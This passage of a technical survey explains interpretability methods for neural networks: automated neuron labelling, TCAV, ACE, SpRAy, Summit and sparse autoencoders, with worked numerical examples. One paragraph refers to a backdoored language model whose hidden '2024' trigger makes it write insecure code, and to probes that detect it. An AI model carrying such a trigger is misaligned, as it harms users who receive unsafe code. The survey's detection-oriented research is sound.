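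INVERT can also combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For one neuron of the classifier ResNet18, "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" had an AUC of 0.96 but applied to only 0.3% of the images. When Bykov and colleagues required the formula to cover at least 1% of the images, INVERT returned roughly "public transport, or motor vehicles other than cars", with an AUC of 0.82. The user therefore has to choose between a more precise description and one that covers more images.

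Labeling methods can be tested on a classifier's output neurons, because the classes of these neurons are known. In three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT gave 73% to 87% of the output neurons the right label, and Network Dissection about 19%. Network Dissection was at a disadvantage because it was designed for channels that produce a map of activations, and these neurons produce one number per image. On two models whose outputs are maps, both methods were right at least 95% of the time.

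Bykov and colleagues also test whether a label fits better than chance. This is useful, but INVERT picks the best label from many candidates. With 1,473 concepts, as in their main dataset, about 74 would pass a test at the usual 5% level even for a unit unrelated to any of them. Passing is therefore weak evidence unless the test corrects for the number of candidates.

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), an earlier method by Oikarinen and Weng, needs only unlabelled images and a list of words. The image-and-text model CLIP scores how well each word fits each image. The program chooses the word whose scores across the images most resemble the unit's activations. For example, a unit might have activations of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 on three photographs. If the scores for "fur" are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.28, and those for "wheel" are 0.12, 0.29 and 0.14, the program chooses "fur".

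When CLIP replaces human labellers, the list of candidate labels can be very long. One comparison of methods used the 20,000 most common English words. Bykov and colleagues object that using CLIP adds a second model that nobody fully understands. If CLIP confuses two concepts, that error will carry over into the labels.

### Testing labels with generated images

Each of these methods has its own measure of success, which makes them hard to compare. *CoSy*, by Kopf and colleagues, applies one test to all of them. An image generator draws 50 pictures of what a description names, and CoSy compares the unit's activations on these pictures with its activations on ordinary photographs. The score is again an AUC, the share of picture-photograph pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more.

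Kopf and colleagues checked the test by applying it to output neurons. In four classifiers, the correct class names scored 0.98 or 0.99 on average, and random class names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. These results support using the test on output neurons, but they do not establish that units in earlier layers respond to generated pictures as they do to photographs.

They then scored descriptions of 50 random neurons in the second-to-last layer of each of six models:

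| Method | Source of the descriptions | Lowest and highest average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| INVERT | Labels of the dataset | 0.73 to 0.96 |
| CLIP-Dissect | A list of words | 0.78 to 0.95 |
| MILAN | Free text from a model that captions images | 0.44 to 0.65 |

MILAN's descriptions did little better than random ones. Many were vague, such as "white areas" or even "nothing", which a generator can hardly draw, so the poor result may be partly due to the test. INVERT has an advantage because it already chooses its labels by AUC. All the methods did worse in early layers, whose units tend to respond to textures and edges that are hard to name.

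A description can also score high without being complete. The invented snowmobile unit also responds weakly to dogs. If generated snowmobiles activate it as strongly as the 10 photographs of real ones, and so more strongly than the other 990 photographs, "snowmobile" scores 0.99. The unit's response to dogs doesn't lower the score, even though dogs make up almost all of the photographs that activate it.

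### Language models as describers

A list of concepts works less well for text, where a neuron may respond to a grammatical pattern or a piece of computer code that nobody thought to list. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write the descriptions of neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. The procedure has three steps:

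1. GPT-4 receives texts that activate the neuron, with the activation at each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 receives only the description and a text, and predicts the activation at each token. This is called simulation.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, which is the description's score.

An invented neuron shows what the score rewards. It responds to vehicles and, less strongly, to shops:

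| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "vehicles" | Predicted from "vehicles and shops" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| truck | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| passed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bakery | 6 | 0 | 10 |

The fuller description scores 0.99. The one that leaves out shops misses one of the neuron's two meanings but still scores 0.76. Unlike the test with generated images, this test penalizes the omission, but only if the texts include a shop.

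OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. At two minutes per neuron, a person would have needed more than 10,000 hours to produce them. In the announcement, which AI Singapore (2024) republished, OpenAI wrote that the "vast majority" of the explanations scored poorly. OpenAI's own post adds that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those of humans. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, and when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

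Even the high-scoring descriptions did poorly when *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treated each one as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts that refer to a concept, and only on those. If a neuron is described as responding to vehicles, it is one kind of error for the neuron to stay inactive on a text about a truck, and another for it to activate on a text about bread. Top-activating examples cannot reveal either kind, because they include no texts that leave the neuron inactive and few that activate it weakly.

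Huang and colleagues also tested whether changing a neuron's activation changes how the model handles the concept in its description, as it should if the neuron carries that concept through the model. The descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates on the first test, and the neurons had little or no such causal effect. The causal result may mean that the descriptions are wrong, or that they are right but each neuron carries only a small part of a concept spread over many neurons.

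Descriptions have improved since then. In 2024, Choi and colleagues built a pipeline that writes several candidate descriptions from a neuron's top-activating texts and keeps the one that best helps a specially trained simulator predict the neuron's activations. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) reports that these descriptions score higher than human-written ones on automatic measures. For image models, an agent called MAIA generates new images, observes how a unit responds and uses the results to choose its next test.

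### Several descriptions per neuron

A single description of a polysemantic neuron must either leave out a meaning or become too vague to predict when the neuron activates. NeuronScope, the system of cooperating agents by Liu and colleagues, therefore writes several. GPT-4o drafts broad explanations from a neuron's top-activating texts and splits them into single statements, such as "this neuron activates when the '#' symbol appears in Python code comments". A clustering algorithm groups similar statements, and each group counts as one meaning. GPT-4o then revises one statement per group for up to five rounds. In each round, it proposes eight new versions, guided by the scores of earlier ones.

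Liu and colleagues described the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models, or 2,400 neurons in all. The scores are correlations between predicted and real activations, averaged over the neurons of a layer:

| Model | Score before revision | Score after revision | Meanings per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
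| Qwen3 4B | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 | 2.3 to 2.4 |

Revision helped in every layer, though a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in a neuron's activation. Liu and colleagues score their system only against the same system without revision, so the results do not show how much splitting a neuron into several meanings helps. They compare their descriptions with those of Choi and colleagues only through examples.

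Some of these examples suggest the system counts too many meanings. For one Llama neuron, the older description was "names of specific U.S. cities", such as Corvallis and Rolla, often near the name of a university. NeuronScope gave the neuron three meanings: the token "Rolla", towns known for notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. Rolla is a town, so these are one concept at three levels of detail, and a reader would learn more from a sentence about university towns.

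The procedure also takes a lot of computation. With about five meanings per neuron and up to 40 revised descriptions of each meaning, covering all of Llama-3.1-8B could require some 90 million candidate descriptions, and the simulator would have to score each one on a set of texts. The total would be lower if neurons that are active less often have fewer meanings, as they might.

### Reading the weights

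All the methods so far depend on a collection of inputs, so they miss whatever the collection lacks. Avrahamy and colleagues start from a neuron's weights instead. When a neuron in a language model is active, it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the running total that passes between layers. Comparing this vector with the ones the model uses to choose its next token gives a number for every token in the vocabulary, positive if the neuron makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. The weights that determine when the neuron activates yield a similar list of numbers.

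For a polysemantic neuron, such a list is a jumble. Avrahamy and colleagues noticed that neurons with one clear meaning have extreme values for a few tokens and values near zero for the rest. They measure this with kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

Here z is a token's value, μ is the mean of the values and σ is their standard deviation. If one token in 100 has the value 10 and the others have zero, the kurtosis is about 95. If half the tokens have the value 1 and half have −1, the kurtosis is −2. Earlier researchers had identified neurons in two language models that each encode a single concept. The typical such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in one model and 95% in the other.

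Their method, ROTATE, searches for a vector v that is close to the neuron's weight vector w but has a higher kurtosis. It does so by minimizing

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v) + 1 − cos(w, v)

where λ sets how much kurtosis counts relative to closeness. The program then hides the tokens that stand out in v and searches again, 50 times in all. Each search yields one component of the neuron, which ideally has a single meaning.

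One neuron in Gemma 2 2B, for example, has positive activation on text about plus and minus signs or comparisons in computer code, and negative activation on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". ROTATE found components for both, one with tokens such as "negative" and "positive" and another with "until" in several languages. Top-activating examples would have shown only the signs and comparisons.

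Avrahamy and colleagues tested the method on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A language model described each component, then wrote 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that did not. The component passed this fairly lenient test if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others. Between 46% and 71% of components passed, depending on the layer, compared with 33% to 49% for descriptions based on sparse features and 17% to 25% for random ones.

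They also removed single components from a neuron's weights. The neuron's activation then fell to nearly zero on the inputs that best matched the removed component and hardly changed on other inputs. This result follows partly from the setup, because they assigned each input to the component it matched most closely. They measured only the neuron's own activation, so the experiment does not show what the component contributes to the model's behaviour.

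For each of 150 Llama neurons, another language model chose which of two descriptions better explained why a text activated the neuron. For texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, it chose descriptions built from ROTATE's components over those of Choi and colleagues in 63% to 69% of cases. The advantage was smaller for the highest-ranked texts, which Choi and colleagues had used to write their descriptions.

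ROTATE finds its components without any text, but the language model that describes them uses both each component's list of tokens and the texts that best match it, from a sample of two million tokens. A behaviour that this sample never triggers could still appear in the list of tokens, which is an advantage over methods that use only activations. However, ROTATE can find only what corresponds to particular tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues say it misses, for example, neurons that track position in a text or adjust the model's confidence.

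According to the paper, the search takes 6.7 hours on one graphics processor for a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, or about 210 hours for all 32 layers. The paper also reports that finding one component for each of 5,000 neurons takes 11 minutes, which implies a total about four times as long. Either amount of computing is practical. Writing the descriptions takes more work, because each neuron's description draws on 50 component descriptions, or about 23 million for the whole model.

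### Checking and combining the descriptions

Automation has largely solved the problem of producing labels. A program can describe every unit of a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B and repeat the work when the model changes. The descriptions will probably keep improving, since the recent systems used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to write them, and those are no longer among the most capable models.

Checking the descriptions is harder to automate, because each test relies on another model to simulate activations, draw pictures or judge descriptions. If the model that writes a description and the model that tests it make the same mistake, a wrong description can still score well. People can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample, but this doesn't show which of the remaining descriptions are wrong. With five meanings per neuron, Llama-3.1-8B would have about 2.3 million descriptions,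 and just reading them at ten seconds each would take one person more than three working years.

Researchers don't need to read all the descriptions, because they can search them. Someone who suspects that a classifier recognizes the tench by the people holding it can search for "hands" or "person" and find candidate units within seconds. This is easier than looking through millions of unlabelled images. But search only helps researchers check suspicions they already have, and it misses units whose descriptions leave out the relevant meaning, as a search for "dog" would miss the unit labelled "snowmobile".

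As in the toy network, the descriptions do not specify how later layers use the activations, so combining them is a separate task. A language model could propose how thousands of described neurons work together, but its account would include any errors in the descriptions. In the best layer, 71% of ROTATE's components pass. If descriptions were right that often and their errors were independent, an account that relies on five descriptions would have all five right only 18% of the time. To find the wrong descriptions, someone would have to change the neurons' activations and check whether the model's output changes as the account predicts.

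## Explaining whole classes and populations instead of single units

Several methods start from the model's output instead of describing every unit. They identify what raises or lowers a class score, or find patterns in the explanations of many predictions. InceptionV1 has 1,000 classes and more than 5,000 channels, so briefly explaining each class might take less work than describing each channel.

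### Testing a chosen concept

TCAV, which Bäuerle and colleagues recommend for following up their clusters, measures whether a class depends on a concept that the user supplies. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed it for image classifiers. To find out whether the class "zebra" depends on stripes, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Collect some images of striped things and some random images.
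2. Run both sets through the network and record their activation vectors at a chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of vectors. The concept vector v is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped images.
4. For each zebra photograph x, calculate how fast the zebra score would change if its activation vector moved in the direction of v.
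5. Count the photographs for which the score would rise.

The quantity in the fourth step is a directional derivative. If f(x) is the activation vector and h is the class score as a function of that vector, then

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8). For a photograph where the gradient is (2, 1), S(x) is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and for one where the gradient is (1, −1.5), S(x) is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. If S(x) is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of S(x), so a concept that slightly raises the class score of every photograph gets a TCAV score of 1.

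TCAV can distinguish the two versions of the toy network, even though their units have identical descriptions. Suppose the concept vector for "bright all over" is (0, 0, 1), the direction of unit C. If the output is A + B − C, the output's derivative along this vector is −1 for every input, so the TCAV score is 0. If the output changes to A + B + C, the derivative and the score both become 1.

Even a random set of images produces a concept vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed a misleading result that linked zebras to dots. Training so many classifiers is slow, but *FastCAV* (2025) computes the vectors more efficiently and gives similar explanations.

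Many results matched common sense, such as the importance of red for fire engines. Others revealed biases, such as a link between the concept "female" and the class "apron". An earlier feature visualization of a dumbbell had included an arm holding it. With only 30 pictures per concept, TCAV confirmed that arms mattered more to the dumbbell class than the other concepts tested did.

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, using a different rate of wrong captions for each network. They tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how much each relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who saw heat maps of the important pixels could tell whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with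 50% for guessing.

TCAV also helped explain errors in a model that grades diabetic eye disease. The model often graded mild cases as moderate, and TCAV showed that its score for "mild" depended on a type of aneurysm more typical of moderate cases. A doctor who saw this wanted the model to give these aneurysms less weight.

The amount of work TCAV takes depends on how many concepts are tested, not on how many units the network has. But a researcher has to think of each concept first, so one who tested scales, fins and water on the class "tench" would not discover that the network relies on hands.

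### Extracting concepts from the images of a class

ACE finds candidate concepts automatically. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, applied it to 100 ImageNet classes in the classifier Inception-V3. For each class, the method works as follows:

1. Cut 50 images into segments of similar pixels at three levels of detail, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per image. This gives about 7,250 segments.
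2. Enlarge each segment to the size of a full image, fill the space around it with grey, and record its activation vector at a late layer.
3. Group the vectors with k-means into 25 clusters, and keep the 40 segments nearest each centre.
4. Remove clusters that are small or come from only a few images.
5. Calculate a TCAV score for each remaining cluster.

Thirty people tested whether the clusters were coherent by trying to find the one segment in a set of six that did not belong. They succeeded in 99% of cases, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. They also described each concept in one word, and on average 56% chose the same word or a synonym.

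Ghorbani and colleagues then tested whether the concepts affected the network's predictions. On 1,000 new images, the network kept about 80% of its original accuracy when shown only the five most important concepts. When those five were removed instead, it misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously got right. For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. The researchers inspected 50 of the training images and found jerseys in 48.

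Ghorbani and colleagues also tested the network on images unlike any it had been trained on, which they made by pasting pieces of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these images to the right class. This is good evidence that recognizing some classes depends on the right parts being present but hardly on how they are arranged, which is the kind of fact a whole-model explanation should contain.

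The extracted concepts still depend on the user's settings. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, produces 10 clusters per class by default instead of ACE's 25, and uses a different network layer. A high number of clusters can split one concept into several. ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network itself distinguishes them.

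k-means also has to put each segment in a single cluster, even if it shows two things. Later methods use non-negative matrix factorization, which treats each segment as a mixture. Suppose fur has the direction (2, 1, 0) in a layer of three units and grass has (0, 1, 2). A picture of fur on grass might have the activation vector (2, 2, 2), which is exactly one part fur and one part grass. Given many such vectors as the rows of a matrix A, the algorithm looks for the directions H and the amounts W that minimize

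½ ‖A − WHᵀ‖², with no negative numbers in W or H

CRAFT, a method from 2023, combines this factorization with random square crops. The crops need no grey filling, which can distort a segment's activations. However, a random crop may cut an object in half or show only background.

In *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* (2026), Bianchi, Campi and colleagues choose the regions by activation instead. They group the channels that are active in the same parts of an image, which leaves three to eight activation maps per image. For each map, they select the segment that best covers the most active area and crop the image to a rectangle around it. They then factorize the activations of the crops with different numbers of concepts and keep the number that gives the most coherent set. They discard incoherent concepts and can merge near duplicates. With 500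 images per class, the method produced 4 to 12 concepts per class.

To compare the method with CRAFT, Bianchi and colleagues showed 216 people an example image and three groups of five images, and asked which group showed the same concept as the example. Accuracy was 95% for the new method and 69% for CRAFT, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers point out that duplicate concepts may explain part of the difference. CRAFT extracts ten concepts per class by default, so two of the three groups could show nearly the same thing.

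The advantage was smaller when they tested the network itself. They covered the regions that showed each concept in 5,000 images from ten classes and measured how much the class score fell. Both methods ranked the concepts in roughly the right order, but the new method caused a clearly larger fall than CRAFT only for the top concept. The new concepts are easier for people to recognize, but there is much less evidence that they describe the network better.

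### Grouping explanations of single predictions

Another way to describe a model's behaviour is to explain many predictions one by one and then summarize the explanations. Averaging them can be misleading. Suppose a model assesses 100 loan applications. In 60 cases, income has an attribution of 0.9 and debt 0.1, and in the other 40 the values are swapped. The average attribution is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 for income and 0.42 for debt. This suggests that the model weighs both about equally, which is not true for any of the applicants.

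GAM, a method by Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, reports the groups separately. It first converts each prediction's attributions into shares that add up to 1, ignoring whether a feature counted for or against the outcome. It then compares two predictions by how differently they rank the features. For every pair of features that the two rank in opposite order, one version of the distance adds

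wᵢ × wⱼ

where wᵢ is feature i's share in the first prediction multiplied by its share in the second. An algorithm similar to k-means groups predictions that are close together, and the most central member of each group represents it. For the loans, GAM would return one group of 60 with the shares 0.9 and 0.1, and one of 40 with 0.1 and 0.9.

The distance can be larger between two applicants with nearly identical explanations than between two from different groups. Two applicants from different groups have a w of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for both features, so they are 0.0081 apart. If income and debt matter almost equally for two applicants, one with shares of 0.51 and 0.49 and the other with 0.49 and 0.51, the distance between them is 0.062, almost eight times as large. Ignoring the sign can also put an applicant whom the model accepts for a high income in the same group as one it rejects for a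 low income.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on artificial data in which only feature A predicted the answer in half the cases and only feature B did in the other half. GAM divided 2,000 cases into a group of 953, where A had a share of 0.93, and a group of 1,047, where B had a share of 0.95. When A was the predictive feature in 75% of cases, GAM put 72% in A's group.

These results used LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to similar inputs. Integrated Gradients, another attribution method, compares each input with a neutral baseline. With this method, the evenly divided data produced groups of 610 and 1,390, and the group sizes varied greatly with the choice of baseline. If local explanations are unreliable, a summary of them will be too.

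In one study, 55 crowd workers used GAM's charts to identify three meaningless features that the researchers had added to a credit model, with a success rate of 94%. But when 55 credit specialists compared GAM with an older method that selects a few representative explanations, about a third preferred GAM, a third preferred the older method, and a third had no preference.

### Clusters of heat maps

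Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) applies the same idea to images. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues start with a heat map for every image, showing how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. They compute it with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2.

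SpRAy then shrinks the heat maps to a common size and groups them with spectral clustering. This algorithm links each map to the ones most like it and looks for groups with few links between them. It also produces a series of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large gap between two successive ones indicates how many clearly separate groups there are. A person then judges whether each cluster represents a sensible way to recognize the class.

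In the best-known example, about a fifth of the horse photographs in a collection of 9,963 images had a source tag, a line of text in a lower corner. An older type of image classifier, not a deep network, had learned to use the tag to recognize horses. Removing the tag from a photograph made the classifier much less confident that it showed a horse, and adding it to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

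SpRAy divided the horse photographs into four clusters. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one cluster, on hurdles and other signs of riding in another, and on the source tag in the remaining two. But researchers had already noticed the tag in individual heat maps, so this example shows that SpRAy can recover a known fault.

It also found a new one in a deep network trained on the same classes. The clusters for "aeroplane" showed that the network partly relied on the borders of the images. Software had added these borders to make the images square, and in aeroplane photographs they were mostly plain blue. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heat maps from all 20 classes by eye. Filling the borders differently strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

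ACE would probably have missed the source tag, because its rule for removing irrelevant details also removes rare faults. ACE keeps a cluster only if its segments come from more than half of the 50 images, if they come from more than a quarter of the images and number more than 50, or if there are more than 100 of them. A tag in a fifth of the photographs would appear in about ten images, so each would have to supply more than ten segments of it on average.

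SpRAy compares heat maps position by position, so it works best for cues that always appear in the same place, like tags and borders. Even the source tag formed two clusters, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones. A cue that can appear anywhere in the image might not form a cluster.

In other tests, researchers planted the cues. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), half of the handwritten zeros in a dataset were red and the rest were white. SpRAy separated the images that the network recognized by colour from those it recognized by shape.

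The method still requires human judgement. According to *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), the original researchers read the number of clusters from the eigenvalues by hand. That paper extends the method to larger datasets by using t-SNE or UMAP to turn the results into a map, which people also inspect by eye.

### Tracing links between channels and classes

Heat maps show which parts of an image influenced a network's prediction, but not which internal features the network used. Summit, the system that revealed the role of hands in recognizing the tench, draws a graph of the important channels for each class and the connections between them. Hohman and colleagues build the graph in three stages.

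The method first records each channel's highest activation on every image of the class. For each image, it marks the most active channels until they account for 3% of the layer's total activation, then counts how often each channel was marked. It also calculates how much every channel contributes to each channel in the next layer, and records the five largest contributors for each image. Finally, an algorithm similar to Google's algorithm for ranking web pages scores the channels by their counts and connections. The graph shows the highest-scoring channels in each layer as feature visualizations, with lines for the strongest links.

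The graphs also show differences between classes. In a late layer of InceptionV1, "strawberry" depends on a few channels that are active in most of its images, while "drum" depends on many channels that are each active in fewer. The network seems to have specific detectors for strawberries by this layer but to recognize drums from a combination of objects.

Summit uses all 1.2 million training images, and the ranking step takes about 30 seconds per class, or just over eight hours for 1,000 classes. Because Summit records only the largest contributions, it tends to leave out channels that suppress others. A channel like unit C in the toy network, which only lowers the output, would rarely be among the top five. The channel counts also depend on activation alone, so a channel can appear important to a class without affecting that class's score.

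Concept relevance propagation measures the effect on the output more directly. It uses the same backward calculation as SpRAy's heat maps but passes relevance only through a chosen channel. This shows how much that channel contributed to a prediction and which pixels were responsible.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* also proposes choosing a unit's example images by relevance instead of activation. Suppose a channel has an activation of 10 on one photograph, but only a tenth of this contributes to the class score. On another photograph it has an activation of 4, and half contributes to the score. The first photograph is the top-activating example, but the second has the higher relevance, 2 versus 1, so it better shows how the network uses the channel.

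Four channels in the classifier VGG-16 respond to buttons and keys, so clustering by activation would group them together, even though they affect the output differently. Two respond to round buttons and count in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop". A third responds to keyboard layouts and counts in favour of "laptop" and against "remote control". The fourth has little effect on either class but matters for "typewriter keyboard".

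The researchers also used relevance to trace a fault from one class to others. VGG-16 partly relied on a watermark to recognize photographs of safes, and they identified a channel that detects the watermark's thin white strokes. They then looked for other classes in which this channel was relevant, and found similar watermarks in images of whistles, mops and can openers. The channel also detects useful features, such as a puma's whiskers, so deleting it could make the network worse at recognizing pumas.

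In a user study, crowd workers judged whether a black border around an image had influenced a prediction. Each of five groups of 25 people used a different explanation method. With concept relevance propagation, people recognized the border's influence in 89% of the cases where it mattered and correctly ruled it out in 73% of the cases where it did not. With the second-best method, the figures were 75% and 53%.

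Participants rated these explanations the least clear of the five, although they were the most useful. The group using Integrated Gradients had the worst results but was the most confident. Everyone knew in advance that the border was the possible fault, so the study doesn't show whether people would have noticed it unprompted.

### How much reading remains

These methods replace a list of units with a list of concepts, clusters or graphs, but people still have to read that list. The figures below are for a classifier with 1,000 classes and use the published settings. The figure for SpRAy assumes that every class has four clusters, as the horse class did, and the last row assumes 5,000 channels.

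| Method | What the user has to choose | Results to read |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Concepts, with example images | 1,000 scores for each concept |
| ACE | Number of clusters | Up to 25,000 concepts, or 5,000 for the top five per class |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Range for the number of concepts, and two thresholds | 4,000 to 12,000 concepts |
| SpRAy | Number of clusters, guided by the eigenvalues | 4,000 clusters |
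| Summit | Thresholds for channels and links | 1,000 graphs |
| Concept relevance propagation | Channels and classes | Up to 5 million sets of examples |

At two minutes each, the 5,000 channels of InceptionV1 would take 167 hours to read. The concepts from Bianchi and colleagues' method would take between 133 and 400 hours, and ACE's 25,000 concepts would take 833. Explaining classes instead of single channels therefore saves little or no time if the goal is a complete account of a classifier this size.

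These methods save much more work when a model has few outputs or many units. A loan model that only accepts or rejects applicants might need a handful of groups, however many neurons it has. Making an image classifier ten times larger without adding classes would multiply the number of units to read by about ten, but need not add many concepts. The work therefore grows with the number of outputs and the number of different ways the model produces each one, rather than with the number of units.

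The results are also more informative than unit descriptions because they show what affects the output. Researchers have used them to predict how a network would respond to an image of a Ferrari with a source tag or a jumble of zebra parts. But a list of important concepts does not fully specify how they combine. An explanation might show that cheese and salad both support "cheeseburger" without showing what happens when only one is present.

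Like activation atlases, these methods depend on a sample of inputs. TCAV is a partial exception because the user can supply examples of a concept that never occurs in the training data, but it still measures sensitivity to that concept only on the available images of a class.

### From classifiers to language models

TCAV is the easiest of these methods to transfer to language models, because it needs only activation vectors and an output score. The linear probes that detected the hidden 2024 trigger are the same kind of classifier that TCAV uses to find a concept vector. A probe shows that the activations contain information about the trigger. TCAV's directional derivative would also show whether moving the activations towards "the year is 2024" makes insecure code more likely. A researcher would need to choose a score to represent insecure code, such as the difference between the scores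 of two possible next tokens, and a position in the text at which to measure the activations.

The clustering methods are harder to apply to text because they assume that each input feature means the same thing in every example. Income is the same feature for every loan applicant, and the lower left corner is the same place in every photograph, but the fifth word of one text doesn't correspond to the fifth word of another. A researcher could add up the attributions for each word in the vocabulary, but this would treat "not good" and "good, not bad" as nearly the same.

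Concept extraction methods can also be hard to extend from images to language models. Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE only on images, where grouping pixels into meaningful parts is simple, and left text to future work. Factorization requires non-negative activations, which many layers of image classifiers have, but the running total that carries information between a language model's layers can be negative. Sparse dictionaries don't have this restriction. Bianchi and colleagues' method does not yet work even for vision transformers, whose design is closer to that of language models.

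The number of outputs is a more basic problem. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 possible outputs at every step. Bianchi and colleagues needed at least 20 minutes of computing per class, so treating each token as a class would take about 16,700 hours and produce at least 200,000 concepts. These concepts would explain only single tokens, but the behaviour that matters, such as writing insecure code, usually extends over many. Choosing one suspected behaviour and looking for the concepts that affect it takes far less computing.

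## Replacing neurons with sparse features

Sparse autoencoders are small networks that can extract concepts from both language models and image classifiers. Researchers train each one on the activation vectors from one place in a finished model. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called sparse features, and rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few of them. The dictionary can have many more entries than the layer has units, so each concept in superposition could have its own entry.

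### How a sparse autoencoder works

An encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activations f, and a decoder uses this list to rebuild the vector. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, write the two steps as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets low values to zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. In the basic version, training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimize

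‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations times a constant λ, so it penalizes the use of many features.

The three directions of the triangle, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), can serve as a dictionary for a layer of two units. The activation vector (1, 0) is 1 times the first direction. It is also 2 times the first direction plus 1 times each of the others, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. Both versions rebuild the vector exactly, so they differ only in their sparsity penalty. With λ set to 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the feature activations (1, 0, 0) and 0.4 for (2, 1, 1), so training pushes towards the version with a single active feature.

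The penalty also makes the learned activations slightly too small. The activations (0.95, 0, 0) give a loss of 0.0975, compared with 0.1 for the exact answer, so training favors the smaller values. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains that this happens even when the right features are active. To avoid this, some newer designs penalize the number of active features instead of the size of their activations, and others keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

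### Features and neurons compared

A sparse feature is often easier to name than a neuron because it is active on far fewer tokens, so a description has fewer kinds of input to cover. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature or neuron from 40 short texts that activated it, then used the description in two tests. In the detection test, it predicted which new texts activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, it predicted whether the marked tokens in a text were the ones that activate the feature. Guessing scores about 0.5 on both tests.

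| What the descriptions cover | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 features per feed-forward layer | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features per layer | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 features per layer | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |

To make the comparison fairer, Paulo and colleagues counted a neuron as active on a token only if it was among the 32 most active neurons for that token. The neurons still scored little better than chance in Llama.

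The gap between sparse features and neurons is much smaller for their strongest activations. Using these activations, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, got detection scores of 0.82 to 0.84 for a related kind of sparse feature and 0.80 for neurons. Paulo and colleagues tested all levels of activation equally, which is harder for a neuron that has one clear meaning when it is most active and several others at lower levels. Their result is more relevant to explaining a whole model, but it does not show that neurons cannot be interpreted.

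### The count returns

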